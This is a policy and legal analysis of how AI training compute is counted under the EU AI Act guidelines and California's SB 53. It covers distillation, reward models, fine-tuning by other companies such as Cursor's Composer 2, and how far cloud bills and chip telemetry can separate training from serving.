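The student's total is 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold, and most of it comes from running the teacher. Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher processes every training token and has more than three times as many active parameters, because a forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes 6. A developer that excluded all teacher compute would report only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

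The teacher's probabilities fall under the general rule because they are private, a model generated them, and they contribute directly to what the student learns. This holds even if the Commission's rule on synthetic data does not cover them because they are not data in the usual sense. Erben and colleagues would also count a frozen teacher's forward passes when it supplies probabilities, but not when it writes a reusable data set.

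The teacher and student can also train at the same time, which developers call codistillation. Meta used it for Llama 4 Maverick, according to Epoch AI. One forward pass of the teacher can then serve both models, because both use the resulting probabilities in training. A developer could exclude that pass from the student's compute as part of training the teacher, or count it as generating data for the student. Counting it fits the general rule better, since the student would have needed the pass even if the teacher had finished training earlier.

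The teacher's training compute is excluded only if the student does not reuse the teacher's weights. Developers sometimes make a student by removing layers from the teacher and then using distillation to recover the lost performance. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, the teacher's training compute then counts toward the student's total, which in the example would rise from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Two students of the same teacher could therefore perform equally well but have totals that differ by a factor of about six, because one started from random weights and the other from the teacher's.

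### Reward models and other auxiliary models

In the mathematics example, a program checked the answers. When no program can judge an answer, developers often use a reward model, which they train to predict the score a person would give. The Commission excludes only the training of this model. Running it should count, because its scores determine what the main model learns. If a reward model with 100 billion parameters processes all 1 trillion generated tokens in the earlier example, it uses another 2 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as generating them took.

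Some methods also train a value function, a model that predicts partway through an answer how well it will score. If it is as large as the main model and trains on the same 500 billion tokens, its updates take 3 × 10²³ FLOP. These updates do not count toward the main model's training compute in the EU, but they often run on the same cluster as the main model's updates, so a developer that starts from GPU-hours has to subtract them.

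Erben and colleagues would count more compute when two models improve each other during training. Their example is a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces, for instance, images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. A reward model that the developer keeps retraining on the main model's latest answers works similarly. The Commission makes no exception for models that improve each other.

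### Whether the exclusions let capable models through

Epoch AI argues that compute rules increasingly fail to count the work that makes models capable. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. OpenAI researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a strong "universal verifier" and reward models, whose training would not count under the EU's compute rules.

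Counting the teacher's forward passes closes only part of this gap. Suppose the teacher in the distillation example writes just 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, and the student's other training data are public. Generating the solutions takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which brings the student's total to 3.2 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The teacher's training took 12 times the threshold. If the solutions are good enough, the student could gain much of the teacher's skill at mathematics while staying well below the threshold.

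The main objection to counting the compute behind a model's teachers is that nobody can trace and divide all of it. The same objection applies to proposals to count a model's whole causal history. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a preference data set that used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

This reply is less convincing when one company trained both models. The company already has the teacher's total and could report it alongside the student's without adding the two. A regulator could then see which small models had learned from very large ones, and could still compare the student's own total with those of other models. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a capable student below the threshold as having systemic risk. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported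 compute.

The state definitions depend only on the number of operations. New York dropped a distillation test that, according to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues), would have applied if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The test defined distillation as using a larger model "or its output" to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. At $2 per H100-hour and 50% utilisation, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the test would have covered models at less than a twentieth of the main threshold.

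It would still have needed a rule for the teacher's forward passes. At the same prices, training the 50-billion-parameter student in the table costs about $3.4 million, which is below the limit, but running the teacher costs another $22 million. The law would have covered that student only if running the teacher counted as part of the distillation.

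## Fine-tuning a model that another company trained

When a company fine-tunes another developer's model, its cloud account shows only part of the compute used to train the resulting model. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and trains it for another 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the company rented chips for less than a fifth of that, and the rest is on the original developer's bills. EU and Californian law use different tests to decide whether the second company, the downstream modifier, is responsible for the model.

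### The EU's one-third test

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a base model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb, so a modifier near the threshold could use evidence of its model's capabilities to argue either way.

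The Commission expects a modification of this size to use a lot of new data and, where the base model has systemic risk, to change that risk in ways the original provider could not foresee. It chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one. If both companies train all P parameters, P cancels out of the compute ratio under the formula 6 × P × D, leaving the modifier's tokens divided by the original developer's. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, whether the model has 3 billion parameters or 300 billion.

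The Commission's 2025 consultation draft used fixed thresholds of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10²⁴ for those with systemic risk, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Under the draft, adding 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 4% of the base model's 9 × 10²⁵, would have made the modifier a provider.

The final test is much more lenient towards companies that modify very large models. A company that trains a model from scratch with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP reaches twice the systemic-risk threshold. If it uses the same amount to modify the 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP base model, it adds only 22% to that model's training compute and normally has no provider duties.

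A modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary only have to cover the data it added. But if the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the EU AI Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible for changes that use less than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. It adds that new data can give a model different biases and risks, which may go undocumented.

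A similar gap exists at the systemic-risk threshold. If a base model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold. But the original developer did not carry out the modification, and adding 22% of the base model's compute does not make the modifier a provider. The guidelines' section on modifiers and systemic risk covers only base models already classified as having systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the modified model as having systemic risk, but it would have to decide who the provider was.

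### When the original compute is unknown

To apply the test, a modifier needs to know how much compute was used to train the original model, which the developer may not have disclosed. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, the modifier can get the parameter count from the files, and a technical report may give the number of training tokens. A modifier of a closed model may have neither figure.

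If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- If the base model has systemic risk, the line is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Otherwise, the line is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

Both fallbacks treat the base model as if it had only just reached its threshold, so they are usually stricter than the real ratio. The company that added 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the 9 × 10²⁵ base used less than one third of the base compute, but it would be at six times the fallback if it did not know the base figure. The difference can be even larger for a base model without systemic risk. If the model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of that is 2.7 × 10²⁴, about 80 times the fallback. A modifier that could not estimate the original figure would become a provider with a fine-tuning run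 of 10²³ FLOP, little more than 1% of the original compute.

A modifier therefore has a strong incentive to estimate the base model's training compute, but the result can depend on the estimate's accuracy. If the modifier uses 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and estimates that the base model took 9 × 10²⁵, its share is 29% of the base model's compute. If the base model actually took 7.5 × 10²⁵, the share is 35%. The modifier should keep the evidence for its estimate alongside its own job records.

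The fallbacks would change if the Commission changed the thresholds they are based on. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the 10²⁵ figure, despite calls from experts and EU governments. The 10²³ figure was still current on 30 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

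### Which compute goes into the ratio

The one-third test in the guidelines refers to "training compute", which covers only parameter updates for models without systemic risk and the cumulative total for models with it. The guidelines do not specify whether the original or the modified model determines which measure applies.

Suppose the base model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all of it in training passes, and has no systemic risk. A modifier uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on training passes and another 2 × 10²⁴ on generating rollouts and private data. The modifier has added 25% by the narrow measure and 50% by the cumulative measure.

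The base model has no systemic risk, which is an argument for the narrow measure. The modified model's cumulative total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which suggests that it does have systemic risk and that the cumulative measure applies. But this second argument is circular, because only a provider has to assess the modified model's total, and the ratio is supposed to determine whether the modifier is a provider.

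The most natural solution is to choose the measure of compute based on the original model's status and use it for both companies. That may be difficult because published figures for base models often cover only training passes, and dividing a modifier's cumulative compute by such a figure overstates the modifier's share. A company that does a lot of reinforcement learning should calculate the ratio under both measures and prepare to act as a provider if either result exceeds a third.

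### California's "frontier developer"

California's SB 53 has no test based on the size of a modification relative to the original model. Most of its duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the 10²⁶ threshold. The natural reading is that the company must use that much itself.

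The table applies both laws to the base model of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that the modifier knows this figure.

| | Modifier adds 2 × 10²⁵ | Modifier adds 4 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original compute | 22% | 44% |
| Total behind the modified model | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Modifier becomes an EU provider | No | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| Total exceeds California's 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
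| Modifier's own use exceeds 10²⁶ | No | No |

In both cases the modified model's total is above 10²⁶ operations, but neither company has used that many. The original developer used 9 × 10²⁵ and the company that modified the model used at most 4 × 10²⁵. Under California's law, the model would therefore be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer, so nobody would have to publish a report on it.

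This conclusion rests on the wording of the statute, without a court ruling or official guidance, and other readings are possible. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training run. A lawyer could therefore argue that a company that modifies the model "uses" the original compute when it builds on the weights, though this stretches the word, since another company carried out the run. Conversely, a lawyer could argue that the total for a frontier model covers only work by a single developer, because the law counts modifications that "the developer" applies. The modified model would then not be a frontier model, and the modifier would still have no duties.

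Counting only a single person's compute could also let a corporate group stay under the threshold by dividing the work. If one subsidiary trains the base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 4 × 10²⁵, neither reaches 10²⁶ on its own. SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue when it measures a developer's revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates. A court might treat the subsidiaries as one developer if the group had planned the work as a single project.

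SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune another covered model. But the original model had to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would not have closed the gap in this example.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The European Commission acknowledged in its 2025 guidelines that few modifications might reach its threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. At least one company has since far exceeded that. In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model, and confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, after users found references to Kimi. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final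 model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). By that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base, or about nine times the EU threshold.

Composer 2.5, which followed on 18 May 2026, uses the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the model's compute to Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning, which is 5.7 times the remaining 15%. These statements do not specify whether the shares refer to FLOP, GPU-hours or cost, or whether they include rollouts. But Cursor's compute for Composer 2 would have to fall by a factor of nine to reach the threshold, so only a large overstatement of its share would change the answer.

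The training also clearly improved the model's abilities. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training on mostly code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on software tasks. On the company's own benchmark, the score rose from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, another public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi scored 65.1 in Cursor's set-up but 73.0 by Moonshot's own account, so the size of the gain depends on which figure one uses.

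All three benchmarks test coding, so they show a change in capability but not in generality. Cursor calls Composer 2 a specialised model, and might argue that these EU rules do not cover it because it is not general-purpose. That argument could be hard to defend, because the model also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web.

Cursor's statements give shares of compute, not FLOP, but they can be roughly converted. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an assumption), the base took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Composer 2's total would then be 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which Cursor contributed 1.7 × 10²⁵. Under EU rules, a modifier that becomes a provider has to include the compute used to train the weights it started from, so the systemic-risk threshold applies to the total. The base would be below that threshold and the modified model above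 it. Both Cursor's own compute and the total would be far below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

Even Cursor's part was split across more than one cloud account. The training job used GPUs in three regions, and a partner, Fireworks AI, ran the model to generate rollouts on separate clusters in the US and Europe. After each training step, Cursor uploaded the weight changes to shared storage, and the clusters downloaded them.

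Cursor also trains Composer on real user sessions and releases improved checkpoints several times a day. The base model's compute stays fixed while the modifier's keeps growing, so a company that starts below the one-third threshold could cross it through small updates. The guidelines do not specify whether to add successive modifications together, but counting each update separately would make the test easy to avoid. The compute used to generate answers to users also appears to count towards the cumulative total if those answers later become training data, because they are privately held text that a model generated.

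### The proposal for a 15% threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed a lower percentage for a different purpose, applying the reporting threshold in the now-revoked Executive Order 14110. Fine-tuning would count towards a model's total compute only once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, from retraining that a developer presents as fine-tuning to stay below a threshold.

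The 15% comes from a calculation based on the Chinchilla study, in which researchers trained many language models of different sizes to find the best use of a fixed compute budget. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that test loss, a measure of error in predicting text, varied by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute. They therefore required a fall of 2% to be confident of a real improvement. In the scaling law they used, loss falls in proportion to compute^−0.15, so the compute has to grow by a factor of:

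0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

The arithmetic is right, but the evidence is weak for this purpose. The Chinchilla results come from pre-training, where extra compute goes into more of the same kind of training. Fine-tuning uses chosen data to improve particular skills, and can do so with little effect on the average error over general text. The threshold also depends on the assumed noise. It would be about 7% if a 1% fall in loss were enough, and about 31%, close to the EU's third, if a 4% fall were needed.

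Some of the paper's evidence points towards a lower figure. It shows three families of fine-tuned models that outscored their base models after fine-tuning that used less than 10% of the original compute. A footnote cites a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of that compute. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that fine-tuning rarely creates new general capabilities, but accept that there may be exceptions. Their argument has been weaker since developers began using reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, which has produced large gains with a tenth to a fifth of pre-training compute.

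A cut-off also creates a sudden jump in the total. With a base of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tuning with 1.3 × 10²⁵ would add nothing, while 1.4 × 10²⁵ would raise the total to 1.04 × 10²⁶. Some minimum is still justified in practice, because regulators could not track every small modification. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024. The EU's one-third figure has no better experimental support, since the Commission bases it on the expected effects of such a modification.

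### Fine-tuning through an interface

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples through an application programming interface (API), and the developer trains a separate version on chips that it owns or rents. The job appears on the developer's cloud account, and the customer sees only a charge for the service.

According to a footnote in the Commission's guidelines, whether the original provider or the customer is modifying the model depends on the case, and an important factor "may be who has the control over the model's weights". The provider is more likely to be the modifier if it stores the new weights and the customer can use them only through the interface, while the customer is more likely to be if it can download the weights and run them anywhere. By the same reasoning, if Cursor controlled the weights, it is the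 modifier of Kimi K2.5, even though Fireworks AI ran part of the work.

But control can be divided. A customer may have the exclusive right to use a fine-tuned version and to have it deleted, while the developer holds the files and decides which changes its service allows. The customer also chooses the data and purpose. The footnote does not resolve such a case.

The answer makes little difference to most customers' own duties. If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens and a customer fine-tunes it on 50 million, the customer adds about 0.0003% to the training compute. The share is even lower if the service freezes most of the model and trains only a small add-on.

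The developer has more at stake, because its own modifications belong to the original model's lifecycle. Suppose its model took 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 10,000 customers each use 10²⁰ on fine-tuning. If everything made from one base counts together, the fine-tuning adds 10²⁴ and brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. If each customer's weights are traced separately, each total is barely above 9.5 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The guidelines do not settle which total applies, as is also the case for several products made from one base.

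The developer should therefore record the customer, base checkpoint and FLOP for each job, so that it can produce either total. It should also record whether it later used a customer's data or weights to improve its own model, because that customer's job may then belong in that model's total under any interpretation.

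## What a cloud provider's records can separate

A developer with good internal records can work out the total compute for each model, but a regulator or auditor may want evidence from a company with less at stake. The cloud provider is the obvious source because it already measures what its customers use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers keep records on customers who rent large amounts of compute, check what those customers report to regulators, and cut off any who break the rules. These checks would include workload classification (working out what kind of job a customer is running) and compute accounting (estimating how many operations it used).

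They considered both feasible for large pre-training and inference workloads, partly based on interviews with six commercial providers. But they had in mind the US reporting rule of the time, which concerned very large training runs. Under the EU guidelines, a model's compute total also depends on whether a run led to the released weights and on how the developer used the text its chips generated.

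### Contracts, bills and labels

The contract for a reserved cluster gives the type and number of chips and the length of the term. The cloud provider can use these to calculate the most computing the customer could have done on the cluster, which is also the upper limit on the computing used there to train any single model.

That limit can sometimes settle a case. Suppose a start-up has rented 1.3 million H100-hours in total. At full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could have performed at most 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no model trained entirely on that account can have passed the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The argument fails if the company started from another model's weights, bought private synthetic data or rented chips elsewhere. For a company that serves millions of users from the same account, the limit is too high to be useful.

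A cloud provider's bill divides usage by account, region, machine type and time. Heim and colleagues think a customer would find this information very difficult or impossible to falsify. They also found that no major provider had published exactly how it measures and allocates usage for billing, so an auditor may have to ask, for instance, whether the hours include machines that were out of order. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which gives a rough idea of whether the machines were exchanging data with outside systems.

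Customers can usually label the machines they rent, for example with the name of a project or team, and use the labels to break down the bill. A label may be the only part of a bill that names a model. But the customer writes the label, and it normally describes a machine rather than the jobs run on it, so a machine labelled "pretraining" may also be used for evaluation. A label also assigns each hour to one project, whereas the hours spent training a shared base model count in full toward every model made from it.

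Even a label written in good faith records only what staff expected when they started the machine, and they may later abandon the run. Labels are still some evidence, because staff usually write them to divide costs between teams, before anyone has a reason to argue about a threshold. Labels are more useful if the developer keeps training, data generation and serving on separate machines.

### Bare clusters and managed services

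On a bare cluster, the customer rents whole machines and runs its own scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to the machines. The scheduler's log typically lists each job's name, the machines it used, when it started and ended, and whether it failed. This log is the best record for dividing a bill between jobs, but the customer holds it, while the cloud provider sees a block of machines that are switched on.

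The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning of the Mellum2 language model on a single cluster of H200 machines. At the start of each run, the developers assigned a small group of machines to training and a larger group to generating rollouts. A bill itemized by machine type would not distinguish the two groups. The software that scored the answers could run on another cluster, so its cost could appear elsewhere on the bill or on a different bill.

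A managed training service starts jobs itself, so the cloud provider has its own record of each one, typically including the machines, the times, and the storage locations of the input data and results. An auditor can add up the hours for each job without relying on the customer's log. But if the customer supplies the code, the provider doesn't know what the job does. For example, a developer could generate synthetic data in a job labeled as training.

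A cloud provider knows most about a training job when it also supplies the model. In a managed fine-tuning service, the customer chooses a base model from a list and uploads examples, so the provider knows which model it trained and on how many tokens. But large training runs usually use reserved clusters, so the most informative records tend to be for smaller jobs.

### Recognising training from physical measurements

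Cloud providers also collect telemetry, meaning automatic readings from chips, networks and power supplies, to keep their clusters working. Heim and colleagues found that providers already recorded power use and traffic between machines, and some also recorded how busy each chip was. Providers generally do not inspect or keep customers' code, data or training settings.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well a chip's own counters can distinguish training from other work. They recorded nine measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation. A classifier that combined the votes of 400 decision trees identified whether a chip was training with 98.2% accuracy.

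The classifier scored above 99% on a GPU model that was not in its training data, but that data included many of the same workloads on other GPUs. When Rahman and Tajdari held out one ordinary workload at a time, its accuracy averaged 97.6%. The AI training runs in the study included fine-tuning and models split across up to eight chips, but there was no category for reinforcement learning. Accuracy falls, sometimes sharply, when someone disguises training as other work, and the method works only if nobody has tampered with the counters.

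Nvidia's "GPU utilisation" counter records only how much of the time the chip was busy, so it cannot serve as U in the hardware formula.

An outside sensor can measure power use without the chip's own readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the weights, when the chip spends more of its time moving data and its power use dips. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a short sample from a real cluster might not.

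*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns what declared work looks like and flags anything else. This suits a cloud provider that asks customers to declare their work. After learning from recordings of an idle chip and a chip serving a model, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing training and 0.6% of windows of ordinary text generation on the test day.

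An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Test programs unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplication, also set it off. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters. A customer serving many models would have to declare and record every type of work, and the recordings may need to span several days. In a smaller check, a detector based on a recording of about four minutes of text generation wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

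In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of a large training run in the power use of a whole data centre. About once a second, the chips stop computing to exchange results, and their power use drops by around 30%. In simulations, their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They have not yet tested it on measurements from a real facility. The method detects the rhythm rather than the training itself, and it cannot identify which run produced a signal or measure that run's size.

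Measuring total energy does not solve the problem of size, because the energy per operation varies so much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, calculates that in the worst case for an A100 chip, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared number format.

Old telemetry may also be unavailable. The EU total for a model can include work from several years earlier, and a cloud provider may keep only averages from that time, because nine readings a second from each of 10,000 chips add up to about 70 billion readings in nine days. Hourly averages would lose most of the short-term patterns that these classifiers use.

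### From physical differences to legal ones

None of these experiments was designed to reproduce a legal total. The table lists the distinctions such a total requires, along with the records that might support each one. "Telemetry" includes chip, network and power measurements.

| Distinction | Bill | Telemetry | Record needed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or serving | Only if separate services or accounts are reliable guides | Usually, for familiar workloads | Telemetry for a rough division, job records for an exact one |
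| One large run or many small ones | Gives an upper limit | Often at a given moment, but not across restarts | Scheduler logs and the developer's run register |
| Run behind a released model or abandoned run | No | No | Developer's run register |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts or serving | No | Perhaps, from repeated weight transfers | Developer's job records |
| Private data generation or serving | No | May indicate offline work, but not its purpose | Developer's data records |
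| Developer's own model or another company's | Only if the service identifies the model | No | Managed-service record or developer's run register |

### Training and serving

A provider can use telemetry to separate training from serving well enough to show roughly how a cluster divided its time, but on a large account even a small error rate can mislabel many GPU-hours. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled about 3% of non-training windows as training. If the same rate applied to 10 million GPU-hours of serving, about 300,000 would be labelled as training, nearly as many as in the European Commission's example of a complete training run. The rate on a given account could be much higher or lower, because errors tend to be concentrated in particular workloads.

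A classifier can mistake reading long prompts for training, because reading a prompt uses the chip's arithmetic units much more heavily than writing an answer one token at a time. When Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published design, the rebuilt version labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The version that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained on ordinary workloads mislabelled only 2.4%, so the result depends heavily on how the classifier is built and calibrated.

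AI development involves running models on a lot of text without updating their weights. A model may grade web pages for a training set, or a teacher model may process text to produce probabilities for a student. According to *Jet-RL* (2026), a reward model in reinforcement learning processes each answer in a single forward pass, the same kind of work as processing a prompt. All of this can count toward an EU compute total. An auditor who counted only the hours labelled as training would therefore leave it out and get the wrong total, even if the classifier were perfect.

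### One large run or several small ones

A bill for 10,000 chips looks the same whether they all trained one model or each group of 100 trained its own. A provider can often distinguish these cases using network records, because chips training one model exchange results frequently. If traffic stays within groups of 100, each group is probably running its own job. Heim and colleagues also suggest checking which machines could communicate quickly enough to work on the same job.

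It is harder to tell whether successive jobs belong to the same model. Suppose 10,000 H100s perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ training FLOP in 90 days, as in the earlier example of a crash-prone run. If they trained a single model, that model is well above the EU threshold. If they trained five models for 18 days each, each model used only 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is below the threshold. The bills, network traffic and power use could be almost identical in both cases. A pause might mark the start of a new model, but crashes and repairs also cause pauses, and a run that crashes 200 times can appear in a scheduler log as 201 jobs.

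Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could declare that it trained several smaller models, and the cloud provider could check this claim against the customer's usage. In the example, the usage fits both explanations. To decide between them, an auditor needs to know whether each job loaded the previous job's checkpoint.

### Released and abandoned runs

Chips do the same work in two training runs of the same size, whether the developer releases the resulting weights or deletes them. Kimpson's recordings included a training run in which the software calculated every update and then discarded it. The detector flagged every window of that run, as it did for training that kept its updates. Since discarding each update made no difference to the detector, abandoning the model weeks later would not either.

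Job status is also an unreliable guide to which jobs contributed to the final model. A job that the scheduler lists as failed may have saved a checkpoint that became the starting point for the final model, while a job that finished normally may have produced a model nobody used. Similarly, if a developer fine-tunes ten copies of a model and releases the best, the cloud provider cannot tell from the computing alone which job produced the released copy. It may be able to confirm that ten equal jobs took place, which helps if a regulator decides to count all ten.

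Storage logs might show that the serving machines loaded a file that a particular training job had written. That would be much better evidence than anything from the chips, but the developer may have copied, averaged or compressed the weights between training and serving. In that case, the developer's run register, or a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, can connect the served file to the training job.

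### Rollouts and serving

Reinforcement-learning rollouts run on the same software as ordinary serving. They differ in the training loop around them, which sends updated weights back to the machines generating the rollouts (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*).

A classifier that examines a few seconds at a time may label a reinforcement-learning job's rollouts as serving and its updates as training. In earlier measurements collected by Gholipour and colleagues, rollouts took about 70% to over 90% of each step's time when generation and training alternated. In their own tests, rollouts took 49%, or 58% when the model wrote longer answers. If the same chips do both and rollouts take 70% of the time, the classifier could label 700,000 hours of a million-GPU-hour job as serving, although all of the job's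 rollouts and updates count toward the model's training compute in the EU.

Repeated weight transfers may help distinguish reinforcement learning rollouts from ordinary serving. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes in 16-bit format, and a developer may send a new copy after every training step. An ordinary serving cluster needs new weights only when it starts up or switches to a new version, so regular bursts of this size from a group of training machines would be good evidence of reinforcement learning. But developers can reduce the traffic by sending only the changes, as Cursor does, and none of the classifiers above used weight transfers to separate rollouts from serving.

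Rollouts are also more predictable than customer requests. The developer knows in advance how many answers each step needs and returns to the same problems in later rounds, as *Beat the long tail* (2025) points out. The developer can see this repetition in its own logs, but the cloud provider would have to read the prompts to notice it.

Sometimes the same job both serves a customer and contributes to training. Cursor trains its Composer models on real user sessions, so an answer generated for a customer can later be used to update the model. No measurement taken while the chips generated that answer could show whether Cursor would train on it.

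### Generating data and serving

The weights can stay the same while a model generates a private data set, as they do in ordinary serving, whereas reinforcement learning updates them. The load may be steadier than customer traffic, which rises and falls during the day, and little data may leave the cluster. These are signs of offline work, but a customer's overnight batch job or a large evaluation would produce them too. Kimpson and colleagues warn that bulk evaluation may have a rhythm that their power-based method would misclassify as training.

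Suppose a company's model generates a trillion tokens of text. What the company does with the text determines how the EU guidelines treat the compute:

- If staff only use it to test the model, the compute does not count.
- If the company keeps the text private and trains a new model on it, all of the compute counts toward that model.
- If it sells the text to another developer as private training data, the compute counts toward the other developer's model.
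- If it first publishes the text, it can argue that the compute is excluded.

The chips do the same work in all four cases, and the company may not choose between them until months later. An auditor therefore needs to trace the text from the generation job to the training data. The cloud provider might be able to confirm that a training job read from the storage location where the generation job wrote its results, but developers often filter, mix and copy data before using it.

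### Whose model it is

A company may use its cloud account to fine-tune another developer's model, serve that model to customers or generate rollouts for another developer. Fireworks AI generated rollouts for Cursor's Composer 2. Any records held by Fireworks's suppliers would list the machines used under Fireworks, even though the rollouts belong in the compute total for Cursor's model. The contract between the two companies is better evidence of who commissioned the work than the name on the bill.

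Physical measurements are unlikely to help. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used signals leaking from chips to recover a model's architecture. But a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model usually keeps the model's architecture, so the original and the modified version can look the same. Even recovering the exact weights would not show who trained them or under what agreement.

Managed services are the main exception. If a customer fine-tunes a named model through the cloud provider's interface, the provider's records identify the base model and the work the customer added. They may not include the compute used to train the base model, which the customer needs for the EU's one-third test. On a bare cluster, the provider does not normally know which model the customer loaded.

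### Who can demand the records

A regulator can use cloud records only if it can get them. Erben and colleagues concluded that the EU AI Act does not clearly empower the Commission to demand customer data from cloud providers. They estimated that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so even with a clear power, the Commission would often have to enforce EU law abroad or get help from other governments. In the US, Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

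Cloud providers also have commercial reasons to refuse. Their customers expect them to keep usage confidential, and a detailed record of machine types, timings and network traffic could reveal a developer's plans. Heim and colleagues write that providers look at customers' data only with permission, to keep the service running or when the law compels them, and argue that giving providers routine access to code and training data would be unacceptable.

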